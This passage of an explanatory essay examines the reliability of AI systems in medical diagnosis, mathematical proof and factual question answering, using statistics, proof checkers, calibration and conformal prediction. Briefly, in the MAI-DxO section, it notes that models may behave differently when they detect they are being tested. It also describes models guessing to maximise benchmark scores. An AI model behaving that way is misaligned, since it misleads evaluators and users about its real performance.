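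The last indicator is scrutiny by a community. Durán's example is the dispute that followed when a team led by Peter Richardson announced the real system's result. Favalli and colleagues objected that baricitinib blocks signals the body uses to fight viruses. A patient who took it for COVID-19 might become more vulnerable to other infections, such as shingles, which in some cases could be more harmful than COVID-19. The danger was greatest for people whose immune systems were already weak. Richardson's team largely agreed and advised caution for those patients, but kept studying the drug, and further laboratory tests supported their original belief. In Durán's view, the dispute helped settle how much evidence the result needed and which errors people could tolerate.

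Much of this scrutiny was of the drug, and Favalli could have raised the same objection if Richardson had thought of baricitinib without the system. The scrutiny was therefore partly a check of the output itself, which is a different way of justifying belief. But the dispute also showed that a drug the system recommended for a disease might be wrong for some patients with that disease. Doctors could then allow for that when they read its next suggestion.

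### What a test result proves

Suppose a hospital tries the mole network on 300 patients and it makes no mistakes. If the network's true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A network with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 tests without a failure about 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate would do so less often. So when a network passes all 300, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* tests without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*.

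Under this rule, showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A clinic that sees 50 moles a day would need 600 working days to collect them. To know that each answer was right, it would have to biopsy even the moles that nobody suspects, or follow those patients long enough to be sure. The tests must also be independent. Thirty photographs of one mole from each of 1,000 patients are worth far fewer than 30,000 tests, because if the network gets one picture of a mole right, it will probably get the others right too.

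A low error rate can also mislead people about what a particular result means. Take a test that correctly flags 95% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). If 1% of people have the disease, then among 10,000 people, 100 have it and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. Of the 590 people it flags, only 95 are ill, so a positive result is right about 16% of the time. In general,

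share of positives that are right = *sens* × *prev* / (*sens* × *prev* + (1 − *spec*) × (1 − *prev*))

where *prev* is the share of people who have the disease. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have it, the same test's positive results would be right about 83% of the time. So a manufacturer could truthfully report 95% for both figures, and a patient who tested positive still couldn't tell how worried to be unless she knew how common the disease was among people tested in the same setting.

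Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose its accuracy is 98% for nine-tenths of patients and 68% for the remaining tenth, which gives an overall accuracy of 95%. In a test on 1,000 people, it would make 18 mistakes among the 900 in the larger group and 32 among the 100 in the smaller one.

Reporting results separately for each group solves this only if the groups are big enough. If a test on 1,000 people includes ten with dark skin and the network is right about all ten, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as about 26%. (With so few cases, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/*n*.) This uncertainty is a good reason for the second read that NHS England recommends for these patients.

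### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that offers large-scale evidence of this kind. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, weighing what each test might reveal against its cost. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) says the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. It also says that the system scored 80% on cases from American emergency departments and the physicians 47%.

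Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the 304 cases were a random sample of similar cases, the system's true accuracy would probably lie between 79% and 87%, far above the physicians' best score. Because the system and the physicians worked on the same type of case, the study also provides the kind of comparison London asks for, although it compares diagnoses rather than patients' health.

The gap depends partly on the rules for the doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier version of the work, in which 21 American and British generalists diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly. They could not use textbooks or search engines or ask colleagues. The 2026 study relaxed some of those limits, but hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект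 перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the comparison included neither. So the study shows that the system beats a generalist working alone, which is useful to know in places where patients would otherwise see only a generalist.

A simulated patient's answers also come from a written case, whereas a real patient may forget when the pain started or leave out the drinking. Journals publish hard cases because there is something instructive to find in them, so success on those cases doesn't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Even a low rate of such errors could produce many false alarms in an ordinary surgery, because so few patients there have rare diseases. The cases are also public, so some may have been in a model's training data, and its score on cases published after training would be better evidence. A record is also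 weaker evidence when a model detects signs that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. Researchers there and at Harvard Medical School had already had an AI model give a second opinion on 76 real emergency-room cases, as part of a study that Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covered in April. Real cases avoid some of the problems with simulated ones, but 76 is a small number. A model that made no mistakes in 76 cases could still have an error rate of nearly 4%.

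### Missing evidence and the face classifier

People assessing a system rarely have all the relevant evidence. Durán and Pozzi worry about what they call "the tyranny of the few", in which people give too much weight to the few indicators they happen to have. A hospital that knew only MAI-DxO's 83% result might think better or worse of the system if it also saw the results for each age group or the objections of specialists.

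They reply that the indicators come from separate sources, so one may reveal a fault that another misses, and that people should gather as many different indicators as they can. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell anyone when they have enough. Durán admits that he has no general account of how much each indicator counts or what to do when they conflict, and he treats every verdict as provisional. Scientists can accept this because they can keep arguing, but a hospital has to decide whether to buy the system. London's demand for a trial against usual care, on the task the hospital has in mind, at least gives the hospital something definite to ask for.

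The face classifier is the best test of the view, because it had an impressive score but very little other evidence to support it. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network separated the two groups with a score of 0.954.

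This score is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that, given one photograph from each group, the network will rate the criminal's as more criminal. Durán mistakes it for the share of verdicts the network got right, about 95%. To get verdicts on single faces, someone has to choose a threshold, and the share that are correct depends on that choice and on the proportion of criminals. In the study, about 39% of the photographs showed criminals. If the network classified 95% of each group correctly and police used it on a crowd in which one person in a hundred was a criminal, about five out of six people it flagged would be innocent, by the same calculation as for the rare disease.

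Wu and Zhang checked their result by assigning the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retraining the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give, which suggests that the original network was detecting a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But accuracy would also have fallen if that difference had nothing to do with crime, for instance if the two sets came from different sources. Wu and Zhang also tried to account for lighting, camera angle and clothing, but nobody can be sure of having accounted for every such difference.

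Reliabilists disagree about whether the network is reliable. Durán and Pozzi call it reliable because of its accuracy, but say that people can't trust its outputs. Durán, writing alone, calls it unreliable because he considers technical performance necessary but not sufficient, and the network had no support from the other indicators. It used no theory of why people commit crimes, and "criminal" is not a natural kind of person in the way that melanoma is a kind of tumour, because who counts as a criminal depends on the law and on whom the police catch.

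Durán's verdict seems the better one, though a reliabilist can reach it with a simpler argument. A system is always reliable at a particular task. The evidence shows that the network was good at sorting one collection of photographs, but not that it could pick out criminals among people it had never seen. This argument answers only the claim that the outputs were true, so the separate objection to jailing people for their faces still stands.

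### When conditions change

A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, as a source of more objective decisions. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may have been the ones who were wrong, but hospitals there could no longer rely on the program's American record, and they had no local record to use instead.

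Conditions can also change because people start using the system. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Durán says physicians regard such a system as unreliable because they expect it to compare patients who receive the same care. London replies that it correctly predicted something different, which was who would die under existing practice. Both agree that if a hospital used the scores to decide whom to send home, it would take away the treatment that had made the scores accurate, and more asthmatic patients would die.

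Reliabilists can accept all this, because they never claimed that a system is reliable everywhere. Durán says that algorithms may be only "locally" reliable, and London's answer to the asthma case is to use a system only for the decision it was tested on. The practical difficulty is that conditions can change without anyone noticing, as when a clinic buys new phones or a new group of patients moves into the area, and the old test results will look just as good as before.

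Updates create a similar problem inside the system. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", Hatherley's term for cases where even experts can't explain why the new version of a model gives a different answer from the old one to the same input. A doctor who has worked with the mole network for a year has learned which of its scores to doubt, but an update may make that knowledge out of date even if the network is as accurate as before. If the old and new versions each get 950 of the same 1,000 moles right but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree about 100 moles. Сизов attributes much of the improvement in MAI-DxO's scores to stronger underlying models, so anyone who replaced the model inside it would also need to ask how much of the old record still applied.

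Without updates, the system would slowly become outdated as cameras, patients and treatments changed. But telling doctors about every update wouldn't work, because they have no time to read technical notes during an emergency. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds. Engineers would track how the system's behaviour shifts and tell its users only when a shift was big enough to affect how they should rely on it. A nurse and an auditor might need to hear about different changes. Hatherley has also suggested designing updates so that the system keeps giving the same answers where continuity matters most.

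A reliabilist can add that software is easier to retest than drugs. A company that changes a drug may need a new trial, but one that changes a network can run the new version on all its old test cases in an afternoon and see exactly which answers differ. This is strong evidence, but it weakens over time, because the test photographs come from older phones than people now use, and engineers who test each version on the same cases may end up fitting the network to them.

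### A missed cancer

Durán and Pozzi describe a system that diagnoses cancer and nearly always agrees with human oncologists. It then classifies a patient with cancer as healthy. According to computational reliabilism, the system is still reliable because it is right most of the time. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors are still entitled to rely on it, or whether somebody should first re-examine how and where it works.

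Reliabilists answer that a reliable system can still make errors. It stops counting as reliable if mistakes continue, but a single one changes little. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 10,000. With one failure, it is about 4.7 in 10,000. If the doctors who would replace the system miss cancers at a higher rate than that, withdrawing it would harm more patients than keeping it.

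The arithmetic is right, but it treats all mistakes alike. An unnecessary biopsy leaves a small scar, while a missed melanoma can kill, so a hospital should count the two separately and may reasonably accept many unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed melanoma. It should also find out what kind of case the system missed. If the mole was of a rare type that hardly appeared in the tests, the failure rate for that type could be very high even if the overall rate is low, which would put the next patient who has one in danger. Looking inside the network may help investigators find this out, and a reliabilist has no reason to object.

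Even a complete investigation would give the doctor only an error rate. In the earlier example of a disease that affects one person in a hundred, 9,410 of 10,000 people test negative, and five of them are ill. She can tell a patient with a negative result that about one such result in 1,900 is wrong. To judge whether his result is wrong, she would need evidence about his own case, such as a second test or perhaps the system's stated confidence.

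## Certainty about a single output

If a doctor tells a patient that one negative result in 1,900 is wrong, the patient may reply that he wants to be certain about his own. "Certain" can mean at least three things. A claim can be certain if someone has proved it, which means it must be true if the premises are. In a looser sense, a claim is certain if the evidence makes it very probable. A person can also be certain simply by feeling sure, whatever the evidence.

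How sure someone feels often differs from how likely they are to be right. Two dice show a double six only about 3% of the time, but a gambler with a hunch may feel sure of one. Mathematicians can also feel sure of a proof that fails. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson notes that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew their proof of a well-known conjecture after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. An AI system proved the same conjecture in 2026, and a computer checked every step of that proof.

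### How a proof checker works

People can check some outputs without trusting their source. If a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Finding them takes longer, since someone who tried each prime in turn would fail 22 times before reaching 83. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can take months of computing, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

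Some mathematical proofs are much harder to find than to understand. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses Hao Huang's short proof of a conjecture that other researchers had together spent years or decades on. Aaronson estimates that finding the proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully understanding it.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which contains the rules of logic. Every step of a proof must apply one of these rules to definitions, axioms or results that the kernel has already checked. The author can leave routine steps for other programs to fill in, but the kernel checks those too, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

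Suppose an AI system has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is a whole number added to itself, so let *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*. The system must name a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. If it names *k* + *m*, the proof checker's kernel can use the rules for rearranging sums to confirm that (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*) equals (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*). If it names *k* × *m*, no rule can establish the equality, and the kernel rejects the proof however convincing the system's commentary sounds. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

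Checking a long proof by hand is hard. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. That version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which is more than anyone would want to read.

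### Proofs with and without human understanding

The conjecture that Keller and Klein failed to prove is named after Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. They wanted to know whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs, which almost never contain a useful pattern. They turned this into a question about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all its switches are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that at least one switch must noticeably affect the reading. The size of its effect depends on *d* and on how much the reading varies, but not on the number of switches.

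If so, an ordinary computer can read the bits that matter most, one after another, and soon predict the quantum computer's answer. On most random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer. In 2026, a research system from the startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence), running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it.

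Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone over and understood it. He had not yet understood it himself. The experts included Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026). *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, their paper, organises the argument into four main steps and relates each to earlier mathematics. Their version proves somewhat weaker numerical bounds because they wanted to bring out the ideas. They used Anthropic's public models to help.

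The Lean certificate protects against the kind of mistake that ruined the 2019 attempt. The exposition lets other mathematicians see why the conjecture is true and perhaps use the ideas elsewhere. The certificate is nearly enough for someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

Later in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to read it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accept the proof but nobody can explain why it works.

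The Riemann proof is therefore opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense, even though people can inspect all of it. It still gives better grounds for belief than most arguments people can follow.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification applies the same method to programs by proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, called its specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years. In the process, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

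To find bugs that crash a program, programmers usually fuzz it, which means feeding it huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them, but a proof can cover them all. For example, a program that reads the tenth character of a name may fail when someone enters a shorter name. Testers might never try one, but a proof that the program always checks the length first rules out that failure for every name.

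EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small test programs, which pass inputs to the libraries, finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library could meet this standard and still work incorrectly, for instance by displaying photographs upside down.

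### What people still have to trust

A proof checker may have a bug. A checker's kernel is small partly so that people can examine it closely, and Kleppmann says that people have verified the checker's code. Running several checkers also helps, as with the Riemann proof, because separately written programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

More often, the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input. Six checkers would not catch the omission, because they would all check the proof against the same statement.

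Such mistakes are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of programming problems with formal specifications used to test AI systems. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, although its creators had accepted every one. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, although the proofs themselves may have been flawless.

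Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the two audits support their argument.

The translation between real software and its formal model can also go wrong. According to the Ethereum Foundation, people still had to trust several things after one verification in Lean, including the formal description of the processor, the tools that convert code into Lean, the theorem statements and their axioms, and the runtime (the software that runs Lean programs). In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes testing a verified data-compression program and finding a memory bug in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

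Someone who reads a theorem's statement has far less to check than someone who reads its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, plus some definitions, and mathematicians can compare these with the textbook version. "This program never crashes" is also fairly easy to state formally, but nobody knows how to write a formal specification for good medical advice.

### Calibration

No proof could show that a particular mole is a melanoma, because no set of axioms implies it. For outputs like this diagnosis, a system can at best give a probability, and people can check whether its probabilities are right only by comparing many of them with actual outcomes.

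A system is calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses the standard definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who applied it to weather forecasts. For every probability *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecaster gave rain that probability. If the mole network gives 200 moles a 70% chance of being cancerous and biopsies find cancer in 140, it is calibrated at that level. If they find cancer in only 100, it is overconfident.

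A calibrated probability can still be uninformative about an individual patient. Suppose 80 of 400 patients have cancer. One network gives everybody a 20% chance. Another gives a 50% chance to 100 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and a 10% chance to the other 300, 30 of whom have it. Both networks are perfectly calibrated, but a patient in the smaller group gets 20% from one and 50% from the other. Neither figure is a mistake. The second network has used more information about the patient, and a third might use even more and give a different figure. Among calibrated networks, the patient should prefer the one that best separates people with cancer from those without it.

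The first stage of training tends to remove overconfidence from language models. For each word, the model's loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a word follows 70% of the time and the model gives it 90%. With natural logarithms, its average loss on whether that word follows is about 0.76. Lowering the probability to 70% would cut this loss to 0.61. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

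Chatbot users normally see words rather than these probabilities, and the words are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models used a hedge, such as "probably", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. A hedge is therefore some reason to doubt an answer, but on questions this hard, the lack of one is little reason to believe it. Some questions left out what they were about, as if someone had asked when "the bridge" opened without naming one. Only 27 of the 471 answers to such questions first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information.

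### Conformal prediction

A system can also give a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, guarantees how often the set will contain the true answer. It works with an opaque network, even one with badly calibrated probabilities.

To use it, a hospital needs *n* moles that played no part in training and whose true diagnoses it knows. It gives each one a score:

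*s* = 1 − (the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis)

A high score means that the network considered the truth unlikely. The hospital then chooses α, the share of patients for whom it will accept a set without the true diagnosis. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This score is the quantile, *q*. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis that the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

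With 99 moles and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives a new patient's mole a 60% chance of being a melanoma, 30% an ordinary mole and 10% a harmless wart-like growth, the set contains melanoma and ordinary mole. For another patient, with a 95% chance of melanoma, the set contains only melanoma.

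The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

It holds if the old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of their scores is equally likely. The new patient's score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a ranking with the 99 old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than *q*, and the true diagnosis is in the set. (Ties can only raise the chance.) The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, but a bad network produces bigger sets because its scores for the true diagnoses are high.

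The 90% is an average over patients and over the moles that the hospital happened to collect. A method could satisfy the guarantee by giving nine in ten patients a set of every known diagnosis and the tenth an empty set, which is always wrong. Real methods are less extreme, but their sets may still miss the correct diagnosis much more often for rare tumours. The guarantee also does not mean that sets with a single diagnosis are right 90% of the time.

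If hospitals have enough cases, they can calculate a separate quantile for each group of patients and get a guarantee for each group. They cannot narrow the groups down to single patients. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible kind of patient unless its sets are too large to be useful. If the clinic's new patients differ from the old ones, the two are no longer exchangeable, and even the average guarantee may fail.

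### Why language models guess

Conformal prediction is easiest to use when the system chooses from a short list. A chatbot can write almost anything, so it may be more useful for it to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some of the false statements models make to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a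 sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

Kalai and colleagues attribute a model's tendency to state a birthday instead of admitting ignorance to the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has even a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

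They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering raises the score on average only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points.

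Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the problem, since tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid inventing anything by saying "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer. Few people would want to use such a program, so the researchers want mainstream tests to reward both correct answers and admitting uncertainty.

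The argument shows that ordinary tests encourage guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. Developers also have reasons to please users, who may prefer an answer to being told that the model doesn't know. Companies that compete on the same tests have produced models that guess at very different rates, so the tests can't be the whole explanation.

### How often recent models guess

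*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that counts wrong answers against a model. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. None of these figures is the chance that an answer is wrong. To calculate that, one also needs the model's accuracy, *a*, which is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. With a hallucination rate of *h*,

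share of given answers that are wrong = *h*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*))

The models' real accuracies differ, but the table uses 60% for all of them to show the effect of the rate alone.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, out of 1,000 questions | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 600 | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 600 | 200 | 200 | 25% |
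| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 600 | 44 | 356 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 600 | 16 | 384 | 3% |

The same rate can produce a different share of wrong answers depending on the model's accuracy. A model that knew 95% of the answers and had a rate of 59% would be wrong in 3% of the answers it gave. One that knew 10% of the answers and had a rate of 11% would be wrong in half of its answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the test, so its high rate applies to fewer questions than the same rate would in a less knowledgeable model.

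These figures also don't predict how often a chatbot will mislead someone who asks about everyday matters, because the test's questions are hard. When the test began in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, so about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's.

Whether a low error rate is worth the extra refusals depends on the use. A wrong guess in a pub quiz has no penalty, so the best model is the one that gives the most correct answers. A nurse checking a drug dose would probably rather have no answer than a wrong one, since she can look up the dose or ring the pharmacist.

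### Is it reasonable to demand certainty?

Pathologists diagnose melanoma without proof, and they sometimes disagree about the same slide. A patient who accepts their judgement but demands proof of a neural network's diagnosis is applying a double standard, which could harm him if the network is more accurate.

Demanding proof makes more sense where proof is possible. Mathematicians normally accept an argument from one another after a few colleagues have read it, and an argument of that kind failed in 2019. When an AI system claims to have proved a theorem, people can ask for a machine-checked proof in Lean, which is more than they usually ask of each other. It also makes sense to demand proof that a program can't crash, if a failure would be serious enough to justify the work.

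People might reasonably hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold experts because of its scale. An overconfident model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics on the same day, reaching far more patients than one overconfident doctor could. But a stricter standard could require a lower error rate, better calibration or more frequent admissions of ignorance without requiring certainty. People expect a good doctor to admit when she isn't sure and refer the patient to a specialist.

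A doctor doesn't need certainty to act either. If leaving a melanoma is nine times as bad as removing a harmless mole, she should remove any mole with more than a 10% chance of being cancerous, by the same arithmetic as the exam penalty. If she waited until she was certain, some of her patients would die. She is right to remove moles just above that threshold, even though about nine in ten of them will turn out to be harmless.

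## Whether people trust AI to the right degree

A doctor who removes every mole above a 10% threshold relies on the network to get its probabilities about right. When she suspects one is wrong, she has to decide whether to override it. People faced this problem with machines long before neural networks could diagnose anything. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

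### Following and overriding

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and overriding a right one is underreliance. Suppose the network labels 100 moles as malignant or harmless and gets 80 of them right. A doctor looks at each mole and its label, then gives her own verdict.

| | She follows the label | She overrides the label |
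|---|---|---|
| Label right (80 moles) | 72: appropriate reliance | 8: underreliance |
| Label wrong (20 moles) | 8: overreliance | 12: appropriate reliance |

She was right about 84 moles, because she followed 72 correct labels and overrode 12 wrong ones. The network alone was right about 80. She followed 40% of the wrong labels and overrode 10% of the correct ones.

A colleague of hers also agrees with the network 80 times out of 100, but he picks the labels to override at random. He follows 64 right labels and 16 wrong ones and overrides the other 4 wrong ones, so he is right about only 68 moles. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns against judging it by agreement alone, which would make these two doctors look the same. The review also says that a doctor who follows every label is not relying appropriately, because she is only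 complying with the system. She would still be right about 80 moles, though, so her patients would be better off than those of the colleague who overrides at random.

Overriding improves the results only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds. If the network were right about 98 moles and wrong about two, a doctor who corrected both mistakes but overrode three correct labels would do slightly worse than one who never overrode anything. So the better a system gets, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. Overriding correct labels is a form of underreliance, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls understudied and says can be as harmful as overreliance.

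Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. They want people's trust to match what a system can do, and to change when the system's abilities change. Trust should also be specific, so that someone can trust a chatbot's spelling without trusting the drug doses it gives.

### A test for warranted trust

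A doctor's trust could match the network's accuracy by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) therefore call trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program with a polished interface. Developers with big budgets tend to produce both better interfaces and better models, so people who trust the polished program will often be right to. But if they trust it because of the interface, they would trust it just as much with a worse model behind it, so their trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change the real quality of the system, and measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

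A hospital could run the test on old cases. Doctors would read 200 of them with the network's help, learn the true diagnosis after each, and rate their trust out of ten. The hospital would then switch to a version that makes three times as many mistakes and give them another 200. If the average rating fell from eight to four, the doctors' trust depended on the network's quality, but if the rating stayed at eight, their trust depended on something else. The test also works for distrust. If people keep rejecting a system after it has greatly improved, they are rejecting it for some reason other than its faults.

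Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested how AI support affected clinicians' diagnoses of skin lesions from pictures. Good support made clinicians more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone, and the least experienced gained most. When the researchers supplied faulty support, it misled clinicians at every level, including experts. The researchers measured diagnoses rather than trust, but this result suggests that clinicians' reliance on the advice did not closely follow its quality.

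The test is hard to apply to people who rely on others' checks. If the network became worse on Monday, a patient who trusts it because NICE recommended it would trust it just as much on Tuesday. Jacovi and colleagues accept that expert opinion can give other people warranted trust, so a fair test would have to last long enough for the experts to notice the change and tell the patient.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that, because trust involves risk, asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This is a reason for caution about most laboratory experiments, whose participants usually have at most a small bonus to lose.

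### Explanations and wrong answers

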